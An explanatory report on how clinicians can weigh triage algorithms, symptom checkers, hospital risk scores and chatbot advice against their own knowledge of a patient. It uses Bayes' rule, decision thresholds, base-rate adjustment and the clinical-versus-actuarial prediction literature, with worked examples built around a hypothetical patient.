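# How clinicians should weigh triage algorithms and symptom checkers against what they know about the patient

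## What triage algorithms and symptom checkers give a clinician

A symptom checker is software that asks a person about symptoms and returns possible causes, advice on where and how soon to seek care, or both. A triage algorithm sorts patients by how urgently they need care, using fixed rules or calculation. Nurses and doctors now often see a patient along with the output of such software, which may be an urgency level, a list of diagnoses, a risk score, an alert on a hospital screen, or a few paragraphs from a chatbot. In this report, "recommendation" covers all of these.

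The clinician must weigh a recommendation against the patient's history, the diseases that are common locally and their own judgement. Some researchers would treat the recommendation like a laboratory result. Others would use measured accuracy to decide whether the clinician or the software should lead, and some want the clinician to form a view before seeing the recommendation. All of these approaches require some idea of what the recommendation means, because very different calculations can produce the label "urgent".

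### One patient's route to a doctor

A hypothetical 61-year-old woman in the north of England takes steroid tablets for rheumatoid arthritis. By Saturday evening she has had abdominal pain for a day and has vomited twice. She describes this to a chatbot but forgets to mention the tablets, and reads that the most likely cause is a stomach bug. Still uneasy, she opens NHS 111 online, England's triage website. The NHS explains that the site covers about 120 topics, triages one symptom at a time and cannot advise on conditions people already know they have. She has to choose the symptom that bothers her most, so she chooses the pain. Her tablets are considered only if one of the questions that follow covers them. At the end she gets no diagnosis, only the offer of a call from a nurse within a stated time.

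The nurse starts with that urgency level and talks to the woman by phone. She cannot press on the patient's abdomen, but she can hear how the woman sounds and ask any question, including what medicines she takes. Steroids, for instance, can hide the fever and tenderness that usually reveal a serious abdominal infection. Nurses at this step often change the urgency level. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) studied 98,946 English calls that had passed from a non-clinical call handler to a clinician, usually a nurse. In earlier work, the same team found that clinicians lowered the urgency of 74% of calls and raised it for about 12%.

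This nurse sends the woman to the emergency department. Staff there take her pulse and temperature and test her blood, and the records system uses the results to calculate a deterioration score, which is just below the alert level. The doctor has the score, the nurse's referral, and information that nobody has recorded, such as how slowly the woman climbs onto the trolley and her husband's remark that she never complains. The doctor may well not hear about the chatbot. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 30% of physicians thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, while 29% said no patient had told them so.

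So one patient with an abdominal problem has received "stomach bug", "nurse callback" and a score below the alert line. These results conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions.

### Fixed question pathways

The 111 website and phone line share one system, NHS Pathways, which handles over 15 million calls a year according to the Royal College of General Practitioners' *NHS pathways national clinical governance group* page. NHS Digital's *How it works*, last edited in June 2023, describes the order of questions. The call handler first asks about consciousness, breathing, choking and fits, and about a few conditions that callers tend to name correctly, such as heart attack and stroke. If an answer is serious enough, it triggers an ambulance and ends the questioning. Otherwise, the caller's main symptom determines which set of questions follows. Each answer then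 determines the next question, and the questions move from dangerous possibilities to mild ones.

According to *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services*, the questioning continues until the caller reports a symptom of a condition that the handler cannot safely exclude, and the point where it stops determines the type of service and the time frame recommended. "See a doctor within two hours" therefore means that the answers did not rule out a condition that would need a doctor within two hours. It does not mean that the condition is likely, because no step in the process uses probabilities.

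Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, offers patients a symptom checker developed with a co-author of the telephone protocols that American nurses use. Bilal Naved, who helped to develop it, told AHCJ, an association of health journalists, that patients sent to primary care complain that their mothers could have told them as much. He replies that the program has by then ruled out an ambulance, the emergency room and specialist care. He is right that a middling result contains this information, but the program rules out those options using only what the patient typed (10 to 14 answers, on average).

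The input also leaves out earlier calls. NHS Digital notes that Pathways assesses only the symptoms present at the time of the call, so it has no natural place to take into account that someone is ringing for the third time that week. This seems to have mattered in practice. Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*, followed 40,261 adults who contacted 111 in and around Yorkshire between March and June 2020. Among those who went on to die or need organ support, people with three or more contacts had about four times the odds of having received non-urgent advice at first. That estimate is based on only about 25 patients, and its confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 9.7.

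### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a map of what causes what, with a probability on every link. Baker, Perov and colleagues (2020) describe one in *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*. They worked for the company behind it, Babylon Health, a London firm that has since collapsed. They tested the system in June 2018, so the paper is now more useful for understanding how it works than for its scores.

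Their network has three layers: risk factors, diseases and symptoms. The starting probability of each disease comes largely from epidemiological data by age, sex and region, so the developers can adapt the same network to Britain or Rwanda. Medical experts estimated how often each disease produces each symptom. To keep the numbers manageable, the developers assume that diseases cause symptoms independently of one another. If gastroenteritis causes vomiting in 60% of patients and a perforated ulcer in 50%, someone with both has a 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 probability of not vomiting, and so a 0.8 probability of vomiting. If ten diseases can cause vomiting, a full table of combinations needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries, while this shortcut (the "noisy-OR") needs about ten.

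The software calculates a probability for every disease from the symptoms a user enters, and it selects the follow-up questions whose answers would most help to confirm or exclude the candidates. The user then gets a ranked list, which includes a disease only if its probability and severity together pass a threshold that the developers chose. A clinician should therefore not assume that a disease missing from the list has been ruled out.

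The software then calculates the triage level. For each possible level, it multiplies the probability of each disease by the harm the patient would suffer if she had that disease and followed that advice. It adds up the results, adds a penalty for urgent levels to discourage over-caution, and returns the level with the lowest total. To use invented numbers, suppose the woman has a 95% chance of gastroenteritis and a 5% chance of a perforation. A perforation would cause 100 units of harm at home and 20 in hospital, and the penalty for sending her to hospital is 2. The total for staying at home is 0.05 × 100 = 5 and the total for hospital is 0.05 × 20 + 2 = 3, so the software advises hospital even though gastroenteritis is the most likely diagnosis. If the chance of perforation were 2%, the totals would be 2 and 2.4, and the software would advise staying at home. A doctor who sees a harmless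 diagnosis beside an urgent triage level may think the software has malfunctioned, but it is designed to give urgent advice when a less likely disease is dangerous enough.

Babylon's version gave one of six triage levels, ranging from calling an ambulance to self-care. A set of rules overrode the calculated result when the user reported certain "red-flag" combinations of symptoms. Such a system assigns no probability to a disease missing from its network, and it gives its advice without anyone having examined the patient.

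### Risk scores learned from hospital records

Developers build hospital scores for sepsis or deterioration from the records of many past patients. They mark which patients deteriorated and fit a formula that separates them from the rest. In logistic regression, a common and simple method, the formula multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a total z, and calculates the probability as 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

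Suppose a patient with nothing abnormal has z = −4, a probability of about 2%. A fast pulse adds 1.0 and a raised lactate (a blood marker of poor circulation) adds 1.2, which gives z = −1.8 and a probability of 14%. A fever would add another 0.5 and raise the probability to 21%. If the hospital has set its alert at 15%, the woman on steroids triggers no alert, because the steroids have suppressed her fever. A more elaborate model could learn that a normal temperature means less in such patients, but only if the training records included enough of them and somebody had charted their steroids.

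The output is the probability of a specified event within a specified time, though many screens show it as a points score or a colour, or show nothing until it crosses an alert threshold. The inputs are whatever staff have entered, as of the time they entered it. Some of these entries reflect the staff's own judgement. If a model uses test orders as inputs, a worried doctor who orders a blood culture can raise the score, which then partly reflects that doctor's suspicion.

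### Large language models

A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, composes its reply piece by piece. Developers train it on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then train it further towards answers that people judge to be good. It has no table of diseases or set order of questions. It can take in nearly anything a person can write down, and often photographs and laboratory reports, so it accepts a much wider range of input than a question pathway. But it won't necessarily ask for missing information. The woman didn't mention her steroids, so she got an answer for someone who takes none.

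A chatbot's output is prose. It may include a diagnosis, an urgency level and even a percentage, but the percentage is generated text like the rest, and a clinician has no reason to assume that it comes from a calculation like the ones above. The same complaint in other words, or in the same words an hour later, can produce a different reply. Product names also outlast the models behind them, so a doctor who hears "I asked ChatGPT" can rarely tell which model the patient used.

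### Counting right and wrong recommendations

The study by Marincowitz and colleagues of calls to 111 about suspected COVID-19 provides figures for the standard measures of accuracy. The results below are scaled down to 1,000 callers.

| Advice at first contact | Died or needed organ support within 30 days | Did neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance or urgent assessment | 22 | 373 | 395 |
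| Self-care or non-urgent assessment | 8 | 597 | 605 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the bad outcome who received urgent advice, 22 of 30 (74% before rounding). Specificity is the share of people without it who received non-urgent advice, 597 of 970 (62%). Positive predictive value is the share of people given urgent advice who had the bad outcome, 22 of 395 (5.6%). Negative predictive value is the share of people given non-urgent advice who did not have it, 597 of 605 (98.7%). A clinician with one patient and one recommendation needs the predictive values, which change with how common the condition is among the people who call.

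Under-triage means assigning less urgency than the patient's condition warrants, and over-triage means assigning more. In the table, 8 people were under-triaged and 373 were over-triaged. Published rates need careful reading because they depend on the group used as the denominator. The same 8 people are 0.8% of all callers, 1.3% of those given non-urgent advice and 26% of those who came to serious harm, so accurate figures can make the same service look safe or dangerous.

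The results depend as much on which outcomes are counted. Only 56% of the bad outcomes came within a week of the call, so some of the 8 callers may have been well enough to stay at home when they rang. About 90 of every 1,000 callers went into hospital within the month but did not die or need organ support, and urgent advice to any of them counts as a false alarm in the table.

Human triage also errs more often toward over-triage. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* estimated under-triage at 3.3% and over-triage at 28.9% across 5.3 million American emergency visits triaged on a five-level scale. People who run triage accept this imbalance deliberately. For trauma patients, the American College of Surgeons has suggested tolerating 5% under-triage and 25–35% over-triage, according to *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*.

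Reducing over-triage tends to increase under-triage, and vice versa. In Sexton and colleagues' data, 9% of the callers whom the call handler's pathway marked for care within two hours were admitted to hospital within a day, compared with 18% of those whom the clinician marked that way. But the clinicians were less sensitive at the six-hour level, identifying about 82% of later admissions compared with the pathway's 94%.

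### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without adequate checking, even against contrary evidence. It can lead to commission errors, in which a clinician acts on wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article about LLMs in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting.

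An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that compared prescribing with and without an alert system that was sometimes wrong. When the system failed to raise an alert it should have raised, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than they did with no system. This comparison makes the result evidence of bias. The electrocardiogram figure has no such comparison, and some of those clinicians might have misread the tracing unaided.

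Either error could happen to the woman with abdominal pain. A doctor makes the first by sending her home because the chatbot's "stomach bug" sounded reasonable, and the second by relaxing because no alert fired. The second is probably harder to catch, since the screen shows no wrong statement to disagree with.

### How many people use these tools

In June 2025 the Royal College of Physicians asked its UK members how often they used AI in clinical practice. Of the 571 who answered, 16% said they used it daily, 15% weekly, and 63% rarely or never. The college had emailed 18,808 people, so about 3% replied, and doctors interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. Of the 305 who said which tools they used, 69% asked ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot clinical questions through personal access, without NHS approval.

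American figures are higher and newer. When the American Medical Association surveyed physicians in January and February 2026, 81% reported "awareness or use" of AI, which is a broader measure than use alone. The survey found that 72% had brought at least one use into their practice, most often for summarising research or for paperwork, and 17% used AI to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. Surveys like these also miss a good deal of triage software, because a nurse working through a question pathway may not think of it as AI.

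Patients have taken up AI at least as fast. KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, found that 29% of US adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. A quarter had used a chatbot to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% had used one to help decide whether to see a doctor. RTÉ's *Majority of doctors using AI in clinical practice* describes an Irish survey of 516 doctors. In the previous month, one in three had seen patients who brought AI-generated information.

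## Treating the recommendation as a test result

Evidence-based medicine has a standard way of handling information that is sometimes wrong. A doctor estimates how likely a disease is, sees the result of a blood test or scan, and revises the estimate by an amount that depends on how well the test separates people with the disease from people without it. The same method works for a triage level or a symptom checker's diagnosis. The clinician has to judge how likely the condition was beforehand and how far this particular output should change that estimate, but doesn't have to decide whether to trust the software in general.

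### Bayes' rule

The chance that a patient has the condition before a piece of evidence arrives is the pre-test probability, and the chance afterwards is the post-test probability. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a result is in people with the condition than in people without it. Bayes' rule connects them:

post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so a probability of 20% is equivalent to odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability.

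A hypothetical symptom checker for serious abdominal disease returns either "urgent" or "not urgent", with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. It therefore returns "urgent" for 90% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it, a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5. It returns "not urgent" for 10% of people with the disease and 80% of people without it, a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125, which divides the odds of disease by eight.

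In a general practice where 2% of patients with abdominal pain have the disease, the pre-test odds are about 0.02. An "urgent" output raises them to 0.092, a probability of about 8%, so about eleven in twelve "urgent" patients there do not have the disease. In an emergency department where 20% have it, the same output raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.125, a probability of 53%.

Suppose the 61-year-old woman from the previous section is in that emergency department and the output is "not urgent". Her odds of having the disease fall from 0.25 to 0.031, a probability of 3%. Then the doctor notices that she climbs stiffly onto the trolley, which the tool's questions didn't cover. If such stiffness is three times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, her odds rise to 0.094 and her probability to about 9%.

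### The probability at which to act

Both 3% and 9% are low, and neither figure tells the doctor what to do. Pauker and Kassirer supplied the missing step in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Call the benefit of acting on a patient who has the disease B, and the harm of acting on a patient who doesn't H. If the probability of disease is p, acting brings an average benefit of p × B and an average harm of (1 − p) × H. The two are equal when

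p = H / (H + B)

and above that probability the doctor should act.

If a needless scan does 1 unit of harm and a scan that finds the disease does 19 units of good, scanning is worthwhile when the chance of disease is above 1 / 20 = 5%. The tool's output left the woman's chance at 3%, low enough for her to go home, but her stiffness raises it to 9%, so she should have the scan. The doctor has reversed the tool's advice while giving its output full weight as evidence and still believing that she probably has nothing serious.

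Software that recommends an action has a probability threshold for doing so, even if nobody has written it down. In the previous section's invented perforation example, H is the penalty of 2 for sending anyone to hospital and B is 100 − 20 − 2 = 78, so the threshold is 2 / (2 + 78) = 2.5%. A doctor with a 5% threshold will disagree with that software's recommendation for every patient whose probability of perforation is between 2.5% and 5%, even when their probability estimates are the same.

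Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. Between the two, the doctor should test and base treatment on the result. A 9% chance of disease may justify a scan but be far too low to justify surgery.

Scores that predict deterioration need a different version of the formula. *The threshold model revisited* points out that the classic version counts outcomes twice when the disease definition includes the outcome. If a score gives a 4% risk of death and treatment prevents a quarter of such deaths, treatment has a 1% chance of saving the patient, and the clinician should weigh that 1% against the harms of treatment.

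### Adjusting a stated probability for local disease rates

Some tools state a probability, and that figure already contains a pre-test probability, usually the disease rate among the patients the developers used. A clinician elsewhere has to take the old rate out and put the local one in:

local odds = stated odds × (local prior odds ÷ built-in prior odds)

Suppose a tool built on a disease rate of 5% gives a patient a 10% chance of having the disease, and the local rate is 20%. The patient's answers raised the tool's odds from 0.053 to 0.111, a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. Multiplying the local prior odds of 0.25 by that ratio gives odds of about 0.53, or a probability of about 35%. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, give an equivalent formula and add that developers often train medical scores on groups where the disease is more common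 than it will be where the scores are used.

That habit can produce very misleading percentages. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the example of studies that recruit one group with a disease and another without it. If half the training patients had the disease and nobody corrected for this, a stated 60% chance of disease means a real chance of about 3% in a clinic where 2% of patients have it.

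The clinic also has to know its own rate, which changes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists seasons, public health measures and demographic change among the causes, and notes that detecting a change normally requires confirmed diagnoses, which are scarce. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) tested and refined a way to estimate the rate without confirmed diagnoses. The software averages the tool's stated probabilities over recent local patients and uses the result as a first estimate of the local rate. It then adjusts every patient's probability to that rate, averages again, and repeats until the estimate settles.

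This worked well in their experiments, but those used collections of images, such as photographs of retinas, and did not test symptom checkers. It also requires the tool to be calibrated, meaning that about one in ten patients given a 10% probability of disease has it. The authors warn that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, and they had to correct the networks' probabilities before using them.

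### When the disease looks different elsewhere

The adjustment assumes that the two places differ only in how common the disease is. People with the disease must have the same pattern of symptoms in both places, and so must people without it. Alexandari and colleagues give the example of an outbreak, in which more people fall ill but each sick person has the usual symptoms. Flores and colleagues think the assumption holds in many clinical settings because diseases cause symptoms. However, they exclude many predictions about when a future event will happen, which need other methods. A hospital's deterioration score is therefore a poor candidate for this simple correction.

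The assumption is doubtful even for diagnosis when a test developed in a hospital is used in general practice, because hospital patients tend to have more advanced disease. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rarer. Suppose the invented symptom checker has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity in hospital, but 75% sensitivity and 88% specificity in general practice. If 20 of 1,000 general practice patients have the disease, it would falsely reassure 5 of them, rather than the 2 expected from the hospital figures.

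Nick Summerton, a GP in East Yorkshire, makes a related complaint in Pulse's *Taking a check on the symptoms checkers*. He says that symptoms point to serious disease less often in general practice than in hospital, and that symptom checkers built on hospital data won't work for his patients. The formula can adjust for the difference in frequency but not for early disease that produces fewer symptoms, so he is partly right, and the tool needs testing in general practice.

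The same problem can arise with a single patient. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* notes that sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is and on other conditions that can hide it. The woman's steroids may suppress her fever. If the tool relies on fever and its sensitivity in people on steroids is only 60%, a "not urgent" result has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5. That leaves her probability at 11% instead of 3%, which is above the 5% threshold even before the doctor has seen her move.

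### Sore throats and recent local infection rates

The best worked example with real patients is about group A streptococcus ("strep"), a bacterial cause of sore throat. Clinicians use the Centor score, which gives one point each for fever, swollen glands in the neck, a coating on the tonsils and the absence of a cough. Under the American guidance the researchers used, a patient with 1 point gets neither a test nor treatment, a patient with 2 gets a test, and a patient with 3 can get antibiotics without a test.

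*Improved Diagnostic Accuracy of Group A Streptococcal Pharyngitis Using Real-Time Biosurveillance* (Fine, Nizet and Mandl, 2011) analysed 82,062 visits by patients aged 15 and over to a chain of American walk-in clinics. The clinics tested everyone with a sore throat, so the researchers knew who had strep at every score. For each visit, they also calculated the share of local tests that had come back positive in the previous 14 days.

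Overall, 43% of patients with a score of 3 had strep, compared with 25% of those with a score of 2. But the risk was 33% both for patients with a score of 2 when the local rate was above 35% and for patients with a score of 3 when it was below 15%. A clinician who ignored the local rate would have treated these two groups differently despite their equal risk.

Bayes' rule predicts an even larger swing. In these data, a score of 2 has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and a score of 3 about 2.3, which would put the first group at 35% or more and the second at 29% or less. The difference between the predicted and observed results is small and may be partly chance. It may also reflect the local rate, which included children and only estimates the risk an adult faces that day.

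Fine and colleagues then tried changing the score by a point to reflect the local rate. When that rate was above 30%, testing 1,000 patients with a score of 1 would find 139 cases of strep and produce 41 false positives. When it was below 20%, testing 1,000 patients with a score of 3 instead of treating them all would spare 620 people needless antibiotics but miss 70 cases. Adding a point to a score of 2 worked badly. Those patients already get a test, and the extra point means antibiotics without one, but the local rate hadn't raised their risk nearly enough to justify skipping the test. For every 1,000 such patients, 62 more people with strep would get treatment, but so would 657 more people without it.

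The same researchers, Fine, Nizet and Mandl, followed this with a score that needs no examination (*Participatory Medicine*, 2013). It uses only age, fever, cough and the local rate of strep, so people can decide at home whether to see a clinician. They estimated that if people whose score put their risk below 10% stayed at home, Americans would avoid 230,000 visits a year and 8,500 people with strep would miss out on antibiotics. At a cutoff of 15%, the figures were 780,000 visits and 61,000 people. Choosing between these cutoffs requires judging how many saved visits are worth one missed case, which is the same weighing of H against B as in the threshold formula.

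Both studies used old records, and clinicians at the time had no real-time data on local rates. Robert Centor, for whom the original score is named, called the home score's goals admirable but its approach impractical. In *When Should Patients Seek Care for Sore Throat?* (2013), he objected that surveillance would need many throat cultures around the country and asked what data small communities would use. He also noted that other bacteria cause sore throats in young adults, sometimes with dangerous complications, and that a low probability of strep doesn't rule them out. His objections are mostly about cost and scope, and they don't refute the finding about local rates.

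### Counting the same evidence twice

The clinician may add only information that the tool has not used. Suppose the woman told the tool that she had vomited, and its output is "urgent", which puts her at 53%. If vomiting has a likelihood ratio of 2, a doctor who then adjusts for it would raise the figure to 69%. But this counts the vomiting twice, and the right figure is still 53%.

A finding the tool didn't ask about can still overlap with the answers it used. Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the finding and the tool's output are roughly independent, both among people who have the disease and among people who don't. The tool didn't ask how the woman climbs onto a trolley, but it may have asked how bad her pain was, and people in severe pain move stiffly. If the stiffness adds little to that answer, its likelihood ratio might be 1.5 instead of 3. Her probability would then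 rise from 3% to only 4.5%, just under the threshold for a scan, so the overlap could change the doctor's decision.

The starting figure can also include evidence that the doctor might count again. If 20% is the disease rate among patients whom nurses have sent to the emergency department, it already reflects the nurses' judgement, so the doctor shouldn't count the referral as further evidence.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who always treat a recommendation as independent of what they already know. In the model, the recommendation helps by adding new information and harms by making people overcount information that they and the system share. When this overlap is moderate, a weak system makes decisions worse than no system at all, and only a much better one makes up for the overcounting. When the overlap is high, either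 the person or the system alone does better than the two together. This is a mathematical result about an assumed habit, so its relevance depends on whether clinicians have that habit.

Radiologists seem to make mistakes when they combine an algorithm's predictions with their own readings. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without the predictions of an algorithm published in 2019. The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged by agreement with a panel of five experienced specialists, yet its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. In the model that best fitted their answers, the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

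According to the researchers' analysis, the radiologists would still have done better with the algorithm than without it if they had made only the first error. A prediction can make a reading worse because radiologists ignore the overlap. Their readings did get worse when the algorithm was uncertain, and better when it was confident. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a more general experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, also found that participants gave the advice too little weight.

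None of this lets a clinician quantify the overlap, but it does make the list of inputs useful. A nurse who can see which questions the patient answered can concentrate on what the tool left out, and a doctor who reads the patient's chat can see that the steroids never came up.

### Clinicians' own probability estimates

The method needs a pre-test probability, and clinicians are bad at estimating one. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) gave short cases to 553 American primary care practitioners, about half of them doctors in training, and compared their estimates with published evidence.

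| Case | Typical estimate before test | Evidence | Typical estimate after positive test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% |
| Breast cancer | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% |
| Cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart) | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% |
| Urinary infection | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% |

These errors affect treatment. After a chest X-ray that showed no pneumonia, 72.5% of the practitioners would still have prescribed antibiotics. The problem also occurs outside America. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports that 414 family doctors interviewed in Istanbul in 2021 and 2022 overestimated the probability of disease in all six scenarios.

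Although the practitioners' starting guesses were poor, their adjustments for some test results matched the evidence. Morgan and colleagues divided each practitioner's post-test odds by their pre-test odds to get the likelihood ratio the person had in effect applied. For a negative chest X-ray the typical ratio was 0.3, the same as in the evidence, and the practitioners also matched the evidence for urine cultures. They did much worse with a positive exercise stress test, applying a ratio of 21 when the evidence supports 2 to 2.7. The researchers attribute most of the overestimation to the starting probabilities, though they caution that some of the accurate updating may be an artefact, since an estimate of 80% has little room to rise.

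If the main problem is the clinician's estimate of the probability of disease before the test, a clinic can help by supplying a local figure. A practitioner who starts at 33% for pneumonia and applies the correct likelihood ratio for a negative X-ray ends at 14%, within the range of the evidence, while one who starts at 80% and applies the same ratio ends at 57%. The strep studies show that a local figure can come from routine records, at least for a common infection with a quick test.

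Clinicians could also ask an LLM for the estimate. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, gave the same cases to GPT-4 in October 2023, running each one 100 times. Its errors were smaller than the clinicians' before testing and after negative results. After a positive mammogram, its typical estimate was 8%, against the clinicians' 50%. But it gave 69% for cardiac ischaemia after a positive stress test, almost the same wrong estimate as the clinicians', and it did worse than them on the urine culture. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so these scores are a poor guide to what a doctor would get today. The cases were also simple, chosen because they had clear answers.

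A cheaper remedy is to replace percentages with counts of people, known as natural frequencies. Morgan and colleagues asked about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The typical practitioner thought that a positive result meant a 95% chance of disease. Out of 1,000 people, though, the test finds the 1 who is ill and also flags about 50 who aren't, so the chance is about 1 in 51, or 2%. The invented symptom checker looks like this in the same format:

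| Among 1,000 patients | Disease rate 2% | Disease rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| "Urgent", with the disease | 18 | 180 |
| "Urgent", without the disease | 196 | 160 |
| "Not urgent", with the disease | 2 | 20 |
| "Not urgent", without the disease | 784 | 640 |

A nurse can read the earlier results off this table without using odds. In the first clinic, 18 of 214 "urgent" patients have the disease, and in the second, 180 of 340 do. Morgan and colleagues suggest natural frequencies as one approach that may improve decisions, but they did not test it.

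### Tools that publish no likelihood ratios

Many symptom checkers and triage systems come with no likelihood ratios for their outputs, but a clinician can sometimes calculate them. In the previous section's study of suspected COVID-19 calls to 111, sensitivity was 74% and specificity was 62%, so urgent advice had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 and non-urgent advice about 0.4. If a tool has several urgency levels, each level has its own ratio, which is the share of people with the disease who receive that level divided by the share of people without the disease who receive it.

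Where there are no data on the tool's accuracy, the clinician can calculate how good it would have to be to change the decision. If a patient has a 20% probability of disease and the threshold for scanning is 5%, a reassuring output needs a likelihood ratio below about 0.21 to make the scan unnecessary. Non-urgent advice with a ratio of 0.4 would leave the probability at about 9%, so a doctor who thinks the tool is no better than that should order the scan. For a patient at 2%, an urgent output needs a ratio above about 2.6 to justify a scan.

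Chatbots are harder to fit into the method, because nobody knows what disease rate a given reply is based on. In *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025) gave 322 radiology quiz cases to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic has since replaced. It got 64.9% right with no context and 70.2% when the prompt said that the cases came from a quiz. Accuracy fell when the prompt presented them as primary care cases. One sentence about the setting changed the answers, presumably by changing which diseases the model treated as common.

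A clinician can't adjust a chatbot's percentage for local conditions because it has no built-in base rate to divide out. The probabilities that the model assigns to its next word don't supply one. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* makes this point in its subtitle, "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". The diagnosis the chatbot names can still be a useful reason to look for a finding or order a test whose likelihood ratio is known.

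## Letting measured accuracy decide whose judgement leads

Combining a recommendation with one's own judgement is hard. In the previous section's X-ray experiment, radiologists had the help of an accurate algorithm and, on average, gained nothing from it. A cruder policy is to measure whether the clinician or the software is right more often, and let the more accurate one decide. Clinicians could follow a proven algorithm by default, or the choice could be made separately for each task or even each patient.

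### Formulas against clinicians

Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also treated patients, made the case for formulas in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He separated collecting information from combining it. It may take a doctor to notice that a patient is confused, but once that finding is recorded, either the doctor or a formula can combine it with others to make a prediction. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with a formula's, on questions such as who would recover from psychosis or break parole. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians.

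By the time Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed the subject in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), there were nearly 100 comparisons, with much the same result. In one, clinicians used the results of intellectual tests to judge whether patients had progressive brain dysfunction. A formula got 83% of new cases right, inexperienced clinicians 63% and experienced ones 58%. When the researchers also showed the clinicians the formula's answers, the inexperienced group rose to 68% and the experienced group to 75%, still below the 83% they would have got by copying the formula.

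*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. They were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially better in 6–16%. In the rest, the two were about equal. Experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones.

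A formula gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, and its weights come from what happened to earlier patients. A clinician's judgement, by contrast, varies with fatigue and with the last case seen, and the clinician often never learns the outcome. The nurse who sent the 61-year-old woman to hospital, for example, may never hear what was wrong with her. Feeling sure is a poor reason to depart from a well-tested score, because the clinicians who were less accurate than the formulas in these comparisons presumably felt sure too.

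In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors applied the argument to LLMs in an essay in the medical journal JAMA. In the opening, which appears in Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, they wrote that having humans correct AI errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance." Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that they expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. It also reports that one of the four runs an AI health company and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

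Meehl's argument only partly supports the claim that an LLM's judgement should lead. The formulas in his studies were built for the exact prediction being tested, and they always gave the same answer for the same inputs. An LLM can give two answers to the same question, so it lacks that consistency. The claim that it should lead has to rest on direct comparisons with doctors.

### The broken leg

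Meehl knew that a formula can miss something obvious. In his example, an equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data. Any sensible person would set its prediction aside, because anyone can verify the injury and it will almost certainly keep him at home.

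The woman's steroids come close to this standard. Her doctor can check the prescription, and the drugs' effect on fever is well known. Her stiff climb onto the trolley is weaker evidence, and her husband's remark that she never complains is weaker still. A doctor who treats each of the three as sufficient reason to override the software will soon do so for a large share of patients.

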